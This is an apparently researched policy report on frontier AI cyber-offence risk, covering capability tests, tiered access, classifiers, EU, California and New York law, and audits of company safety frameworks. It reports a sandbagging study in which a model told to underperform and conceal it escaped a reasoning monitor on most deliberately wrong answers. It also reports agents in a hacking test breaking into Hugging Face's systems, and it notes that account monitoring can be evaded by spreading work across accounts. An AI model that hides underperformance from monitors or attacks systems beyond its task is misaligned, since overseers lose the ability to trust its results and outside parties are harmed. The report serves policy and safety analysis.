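Human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, come closest to measuring the risk that Amazon and Microsoft say they are worried about. They are also feasible for cyber offence, because participants can attack a copy of a system. Yet only two of the more than 40 public documents on cyber testing listed by the Frontier Model Forum include an uplift study, both from 2024. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that developers mostly infer how much a model helps people from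 how well it works alone. This inference is probably safe for strong models, because a beginner can hand them the whole task. It is less safe for weaker models, which might fail every task alone and still save a skilled attacker weeks of work.

Any of these tests can also underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was instructed to underperform, so this isn't evidence that it does so without being told to, but a developer should be wary of trusting a surprisingly low score.

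### When a model scores near the maximum

Cyber tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because its models were scoring so close to the maximum. A near-maximum score doesn't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far stronger, but it does show that the model isn't weak, which is a good reason to begin testing for the next threshold.

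The replacements may not last long either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently published flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so.

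Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber skills, tried Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra succeed against a hardened browser and operating system, perhaps because the targets or conditions were different. Irregular's result raises some doubt about whether Astra could do the same to "many" hardened systems, as the Critical threshold requires, though it doesn't refute what OpenAI's experts saw. OpenAI made the cautious choice and declared the model Critical. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have used the same evidence to argue for more testing.

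### Why the same request can be attack or defence

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "Find vulnerabilities in my code", a routine request from a programmer that a thief might also make about someone else's code. Asking what the user wants to do next doesn't always distinguish the two. Security teams often build a working demonstration of an attack to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first, and a criminal would want the same demonstration.

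Far more people have a legitimate reason to ask whether a program is secure than to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, although biology also has dual uses and OpenAI runs an access programme for life scientists too. Someone planning a biological attack would probably also need help with a series of laboratory problems, which gives the developer many chances to refuse. A user planning a cyberattack can divide the work into steps that each look harmless and spread them across several sessions and accounts.

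SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI separately tested whether its cyber safeguards hindered useful defensive work, and found that Astra with standard access completed only 2.4% of the tasks that called for a demonstration attack. The tests had different purposes, so the comparison is rough. But a filter seems able to separate most harmful biology requests from most harmless ones by their content, while in cyber offence the developer often needs to know who is asking.

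### The safeguards

This is why OpenAI and some other developers offer **tiered access**. Under OpenAI's scheme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Verified defenders can then use a setting called Daybreak Blue, which blocks less of their work:

| Task for Astra | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building a demonstration attack | 2.4% | 92% |
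| Carrying out mock attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. It completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which presumably went beyond what defenders need. Tiered access therefore seems to work well for people who get through the checks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fake credentials, that trusted people change jobs or turn out to be the threat, and that small organisations may lack the staff to satisfy strict vetting. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software might have a good reason to want the model but no employer to vouch for them.

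Everyone else's requests go through classifiers. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies the kind of risk and blocks the reply if it is too dangerous. For riskier uses, another detector monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause a reply while Astra is generating it. Astra is also trained to refuse dangerous requests. On prompts that OpenAI designed to get around this training, it refused 91.5% of cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

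Account monitoring is meant to catch patterns that can't be seen in a single request, such as repeated attempts to combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI may respond by watching the account more closely, refusing more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, or banning the user. It calls this a coarse tool, because a diligent security researcher can look a lot like an attacker. People can also evade it by spreading their work over many accounts.

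These measures would be of little use against a thief with a copy of the model. OpenAI requires its High security controls for a model at its High cyber level, and for Astra it added encryption and tighter limits on access to the weights. Google recommends security aimed mainly at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but argues that automated defences and adaptation by society would limit the damage from a theft, so stricter security would not be worth the harm to innovation. That argument is plausible over several years but weaker for the first weeks after a theft, when many organisations would not yet have fixed the flaws that the stolen model could find.

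### What the industry has agreed, and what it hasn't

The Frontier Model Forum's paper of 13 February 2026 came from discussions among the Forum's member companies, so it describes common practice more than it sets an independent standard. It finds that most cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out complete attacks by itself.

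The paper's most useful recommendation is that companies should base decisions on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. They should look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold attackers back, such as finding an unknown flaw or writing complex malware, and ask whether the model does these things significantly better than existing tools. The paper also suggests using the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter, then comparing the new model with an older one to see whether anything relevant has changed. It recommends testing safeguards in the form customers will encounter, with help from outside specialists.

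Much of what a company would need to know to apply a threshold is still unsettled. Companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the Forum has no agreed definition of these words. There is also no agreement on what counts as a well-protected target. Apart from Microsoft's highest level, most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and leave out expert, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do more harm with it. It is also unclear how to compare a model that helps thousands of beginners a little with one that helps a single attacker a lot.

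The paper also equates naming a hazard with setting a threshold. Its table of thresholds includes Anthropic, which had only listed cyber operations for further study. The Forum says only that the field is too young to know how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, which is the question that matters most in practice.

### OpenAI's first High model, and its first Critical one

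OpenAI chose to act before it was sure that a model had High cyber capability. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to do so. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more careful in the system card. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but the model had passed all three of the company's tests, and OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for the label.

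GPT-5.3-Codex was not obviously much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched the earlier model on capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not quite consistent enough to be rated High. A three-point gain would not normally change how a company releases a product, but OpenAI had decided in advance what it would do when a model reached High.

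OpenAI released the model with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and according to its *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company began a trial of tiered access the same day and promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. It strengthened these safeguards with later releases.

OpenAI's rules on who decides are fairly clear. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may not sell a High model until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Google, an "appropriate governance function" must review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, and then accept the remaining risk. The framework does not identify who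 makes that judgement.

OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is much stricter. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

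OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, when agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work.

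The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable model, pay for extra monitoring and restrict what most customers could do with the model. But OpenAI never stopped development altogether. It could argue that work which met the new requirements was already safe enough to continue, and that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. The framework did not define the Critical safeguards beforehand, so OpenAI had to write the standard, judge whether it had complied and decide when to resume, in less than four weeks and with a finished product waiting.

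## Which hazards laws and official codes require by name

The European Union, California and New York all name some form of cyber offence as a hazard that the largest AI developers must address. The EU's code covers criminals who use a model as a tool, and developers who sign it must set a measurable threshold. California and New York cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, and they do not expressly require a threshold for it. None of the three specifies how much hacking skill is too much.

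### Four risks that EU signatories must always assess

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers, and the Code offers them one way to fulfil those duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. The text, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four "specified systemic risks":

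- **CBRN:** a model enables attacks or accidents involving these weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

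The Code's cyber offence category includes both lower barriers for new attackers and greater damage by existing ones, so it covers expert, well-funded groups, which most company thresholds leave out. The Code treats automated AI research as a possible source of other risks, mainly loss of control, and does not list it separately. Companies with a separate threshold for it therefore go further than the Code requires.

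### How signatories look for other risks

A signatory must also search for systemic risks that are not on the list. It does this in three steps.

1. **Compile a list of candidates.** The developer considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, from damage to public mental health to concentration of power. The developer must take into account incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
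2. **Analyse each candidate.** The developer asks how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms and whether anyone could reverse it. It also looks at possible sources, which include a model's skills, its tendencies, the tools it can use and the number of people using it.
3. **Decide which candidates are systemic.** A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

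Suppose a developer learns that some users have become emotionally dependent on its chatbot and stopped seeing their friends. This is a risk to public mental health, so it belongs on the list of candidates. If people became just as dependent on much weaker models, the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and the developer can drop it. If the new model's better memory and persuasiveness make the problem much worse, the developer may have to keep it on the list.

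This is more demanding than the promise companies made in Seoul to test for novel threats, because a signatory that identifies a new risk must also analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. The third step leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, but the developer can't leave out any of the four specified risks, such as cyber offence, even if it thinks that risk is too unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

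### From a named risk to a release decision

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then compares the results with the "risk tiers" defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer whose model reaches its top cyber tier therefore has to define a higher one.

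The Code says developers must use tiers for the four specified risks, though they may use another criterion for risks they identify themselves if tiers are unsuitable. This matters most for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI will not track a hazard under its Preparedness Framework until the hazard can be measured. The Code requires a measurable tier anyway, so signatories have to develop a test even if the first versions are poor.

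The framework must describe in advance, at a high level, the safeguards that each tier would require. A developer should then be less likely to have to write the standard while a finished model is waiting, as OpenAI did with Astra, though a high-level description can still be very vague. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

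A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code thus requires all five elements of coverage for the four specified risks. Each developer chooses the level of each tier and judges what is acceptable, so two signatories could set very different limits on cyber offence. They must justify those limits to the AI Office, which receives the full, unredacted framework.

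### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

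The Commission could not fine developers for neglecting those duties during the first year. The AI Act gave it that power from 2 August 2026, with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act and not the Code, so a signatory that skipped its cyber tests would not automatically owe a fine, but it would lose its simplest way of proving that it had complied with the Act.

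Enforcement also depends on whether the AI Office can assess what developers send it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they still urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI developments.

### What California counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

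The statute combines a general limit on harm with a list of hazards. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

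- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or does something under the same conditions that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording makes a large difference for cyber offence. Each of the invented incidents below causes $2 billion in damage.

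| Incident | Within SB 53's definition? | Within the EU's four risks? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal tells a model to attack hospitals, then leaves it to choose the targets and methods | Probably | Yes |
| A skilled gang uses a model to write its attack software but directs the operation itself | Probably not, because people supervise the attack | Yes |
| Models working alone extort $2 million from each of 1,000 companies | Unclear, because this may not be a single incident | Yes |
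| A government uses a model to deceive voters, and the unrest afterwards destroys property | No | Yes |

It is strange that the definition excludes the second incident, since a company that sells access to a model has good reason to worry about skilled gangs. For CBRN weapons, California counts a model's expert help even if a person directs every step of the attack. The gap may matter less in practice, because a model that can attack hospitals by itself can usually help a gang do so too, so a threshold for autonomous attacks would often cover both. But a developer that wanted to do the minimum could test only for autonomous cyberattacks.

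SB 53 uses a stricter baseline than some companies do for judging what harm a model adds. It excludes harm from information only if people can already find that information in much the same form somewhere other than in a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's instructions for making a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones, as it could under Meta's approach to uplift.

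### What a Californian framework has to contain

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. Most of them correspond to elements of coverage:

| Element | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|
| Name | Nothing separate, but the framework has to address catastrophic risk as the law defines it |
| Threshold | How it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
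| Test | How it assesses models against those thresholds, and how it uses outside assessors |
| Safeguard | How it applies safeguards in response to the results, and how it protects unreleased model weights |
| Decision rule | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework |

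The others are how the company uses national, international and industry standards, updates the framework, responds to safety incidents, and handles risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statute doesn't expressly require a separate threshold for each of the three pathways, and it doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that crosses one. It does require the developer to comply with whatever it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As a side effect, a company that makes precise promises gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that makes vague promises. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, public embarrassment is probably a bigger incentive than the penalty.

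Critics and supporters of SB 53 disagree about how well California can check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general will have to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and suspicion. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take the view that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices but enables public bodies to verify what the companies claim.

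The statute provides some means of verification. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report violations. But it gives no official the power to inspect a model or require an outside audit, so the critics seem right that verification still depends heavily on what companies and their staff choose to disclose.

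There is little public evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made models safer. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual summaries of incidents only in 2027. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how much detail a framework must include. That decision will largely determine whether one sentence on cyberattacks is enough. They also want California to develop a stronger group of evaluators, get better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

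### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's law mainly in how the state will supervise developers.

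| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Standard for the framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
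| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. The required subjects are the same, but the words "in detail" could matter in court if a developer had written only one vague sentence about cyberattacks. New York's new office can also make rules and consider asking for more information, which may prove more useful than the higher fine. The office could press developers to explain their cyber thresholds without another law. It probably couldn't add harmful manipulation to the list, because the statute defines catastrophic risk.

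Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says governments and companies increasingly agree because each influences the other. The influence on companies is clearest in the new documents they have written for regulators.

### Two frameworks at one company

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, in a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that it would use this framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

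The compliance framework explicitly covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic said that it contains a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities in these categories and explains the company's approach to safeguards. Anthropic is therefore an exception on cyber offence only in its voluntary policy. The announcement doesn't specify what level of hacking skill defines a tier, what tests Anthropic uses or which safeguards follow, so it doesn't show how demanding the commitment is.

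Anthropic expected its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to go beyond the law in places or to differ from it. But two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, which now covers less than the law does on these hazards. Anthropic may have thought that the compliance framework made those parts redundant, but it didn't give that reason.

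The division also affects which changes Anthropic must explain. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic treats the compliance framework as its framework under the law, it would have to explain dropping cyber offence from it. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would probably not in itself violate SB 53, but a materially misleading statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could.

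OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework. TensorFeed describes the general arrangement as one policy that a company can revise at will and another that it cannot quietly abandon. Aesop Academy reports that OpenAI's new framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the EU's four specified risks. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a year earlier and had left most aspects of loss of control as subjects for research, so it very likely included both in the new framework because of the Code.

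The approaching legal deadlines also seem to have prompted companies to publish fuller frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all done so as the deadlines neared, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Naming hazards in law can evidently lead companies to write about them, but companies may still leave out the parts that would constrain them most.

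### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

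Before a release could be blocked, independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would examine the company and its models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

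The draft's harm figures match California's, but the word "imminent" makes its standard much harder to meet. California asks developers to prepare for risks that are foreseeable and material. A test might show that a model can break into well-protected banks, yet a judge could reasonably conclude that no disaster was imminent because nobody was known to be planning an attack. Capability thresholds are meant to let a company act before anyone has such a plan. The draft also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's list includes.

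Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Stanciuc reports three objections:

- The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft was weaker because it set no standards or licensing for evaluators and made models harder to block.
- Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.
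- Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Bullock's worry is persuasive because the developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. The draft would ban payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

Another dispute was over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The draft would have displaced some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They include the kind of rule that led Anthropic to publish a framework covering cyber offence, so a federal law would need to impose equally strong duties to avoid weakening that coverage. Anthropic conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

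TechSpot quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft bill represented proposals the company had been making since June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the June proposal also counted AI that automates its own research as a catastrophic risk. But the draft bill didn't make this a ground for blocking a model. The June proposal had also opposed preemption unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the proposal recommended.

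Other lawmakers and officials soon moved to add the missing category. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November that treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI by itself, as a new kind of catastrophic risk. A day earlier, California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that called for powers to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to begin work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

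## How to audit a framework's coverage, and what published audits found

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both grade AI companies' safety frameworks, but readers can learn little from the overall grades about which hazards a company has left out. SaferAI gave its top score to a framework with no threshold for cyber offence. The Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's grade for its framework a few months after Anthropic had removed cyber offence from it. Both organisations were grading how well companies manage risk in general rather than which hazards they cover. To find gaps, an auditor has to score each hazard separately and decide beforehand which documents count.

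### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is probably the most detailed published audit. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with any relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement.

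A company scored 0% on a criterion for not mentioning the subject in its framework, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked that the results were consistent.

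Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. SaferAI expected low scores because it was holding a young industry to standards that older ones took decades to develop. But it also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without developing new practices.

The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. It leaves out the February 2026 rewrite, which came after the assessment period, and the separate compliance framework, which SaferAI considered less comprehensive than version 2.2. The 34% applies to a policy that Anthropic no longer uses. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the third-ranked framework, from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

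### What SaferAI found about coverage

Three of SaferAI's criteria directly concerned gaps in coverage: whether a framework covered the main hazards in the research literature, whether the company justified leaving any out, and whether it had a process for finding hazards that nobody had listed.

| Company | Overall | Covers known hazards | Justifies omissions | Looks for unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
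| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

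Of the twelve companies, nine monitored between two and four hazard domains. OpenAI had the highest average across the two columns on known hazards, at 63%, followed by Google DeepMind at 43%. The overall ranking is a poor guide to these results. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, scored twice as high as Meta for the hazards it covered but about half as high overall.

Few companies explained their omissions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a hazard but didn't explain which criterion each excluded hazard failed. Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on these dangers was too immature. SaferAI still gave it only 10%, objecting that Cohere hadn't explained how it reached this conclusion, which most other companies don't share, or what would change its mind.

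The results on unknown hazards were the worst. Amazon got its 10% for mentioning that its red teamers, specialists who probe a model for weaknesses, help to reveal emerging capabilities. No company committed to a process for finding new categories of risk before release. In its first framework, OpenAI planned a dedicated workstream for new categories and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete, but it later dropped this part. Meta does better after release, because it holds periodic threat-modelling exercises with experts and is willing to add new hazards.

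An audit that only counts hazards can also record an improvement when a company has committed itself to less. When Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, it replaced two cyber thresholds and their numerical benchmarks with a single general definition, and it stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions.

### How little an omission costs

SaferAI published its weights, so it is possible to work out how much of the overall score depends on naming hazards. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, and risk identification is one of them. Known hazards make up 40% of that group, split equally between covering them and justifying omissions. Covering known hazards is therefore worth

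25% × 40% × 50% = 5%

of the total, or 5 points out of 100. Justifying omissions is worth another 5, and so is looking for unknown hazards.

A company that named no hazards would lose the first 5 points, and presumably many more, because it would have nothing to set thresholds for. A company that left out one or two would lose far fewer. Google DeepMind scored 75% for covering all four hazards on SaferAI's list. Anthropic, which made no commitment on manipulation and listed cyber operations only for further study, scored 50%. That difference is worth 1.25 of the 5 points, the same amount Anthropic earned by scoring 100% on a single criterion about how often companies test their models.

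The criteria on thresholds add little to the penalty. Describing thresholds in words and putting numbers on them are worth about 2.2 points each. SaferAI asked for thresholds for "all risks", but the scorers seem to have considered mainly the hazards each company had chosen. Anthropic tied with OpenAI and Meta for the top score on describing thresholds in words, even though it had no thresholds for cyber offence.

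If removing cyber operations in 2026 had halved Anthropic's score for covering known hazards, and nothing else had changed, its total would have fallen from about 34% to 33%, roughly level with OpenAI's.

A good argument for giving the list of hazards so little weight is that naming a hazard is easy, and a heavier weight would reward companies for publishing long lists. But the low weight also means that the 34% is not evidence that Anthropic's policy covered the right hazards.

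Small scoring decisions can matter more than an omission does. Under the rubric, a company meets the criterion on omissions if it covers all four hazards and breaks loss of control into more specific risks. SaferAI credited Google DeepMind with doing both but gave it only 10% on that criterion. Full marks would have raised DeepMind's total from 20% to about 25%, past Meta and level with G42. In a smaller slip, SaferAI criticised Amazon for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons immediately after noting that Amazon covers CBRN, which includes them. Outsiders can find these inconsistencies only because SaferAI published its reasoning.

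### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the panel graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel used public material and survey answers from five of the companies (Fortune, 2025). The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and added the French company Mistral.

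| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
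| DeepSeek | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

The scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0. Small changes shouldn't be taken too seriously. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 points, which turned its C+ into a C in the summary table, although it is still listed as a C+ in the text of the 2026 edition. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms.

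For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's four groups of criteria and some of its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. Panellists chose how much weight to give each criterion, and the institute averaged their grades. This lets an expert mark a company down heavily for one serious gap, but readers can't calculate how much a missing hazard lowered a company's grade, as they can with SaferAI's weights.

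Anthropic's rise from C+ to B− is the most surprising result, because between the two editions it dropped cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy and weakened its promise to pause. The panel noticed the change to the pause, and one member wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also valued Anthropic's detailed definitions, its designated officer for the policy and its plans for outside review. The institute's summary of the panel's views on frameworks criticises Meta over chemical and biological risks but doesn't mention cyber offence.

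Other experts viewed the rewrite more favorably. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Auditors could easily give the same text opposite scores, depending on whether they reward strong commitments or believable ones.

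### Why the rankings differ

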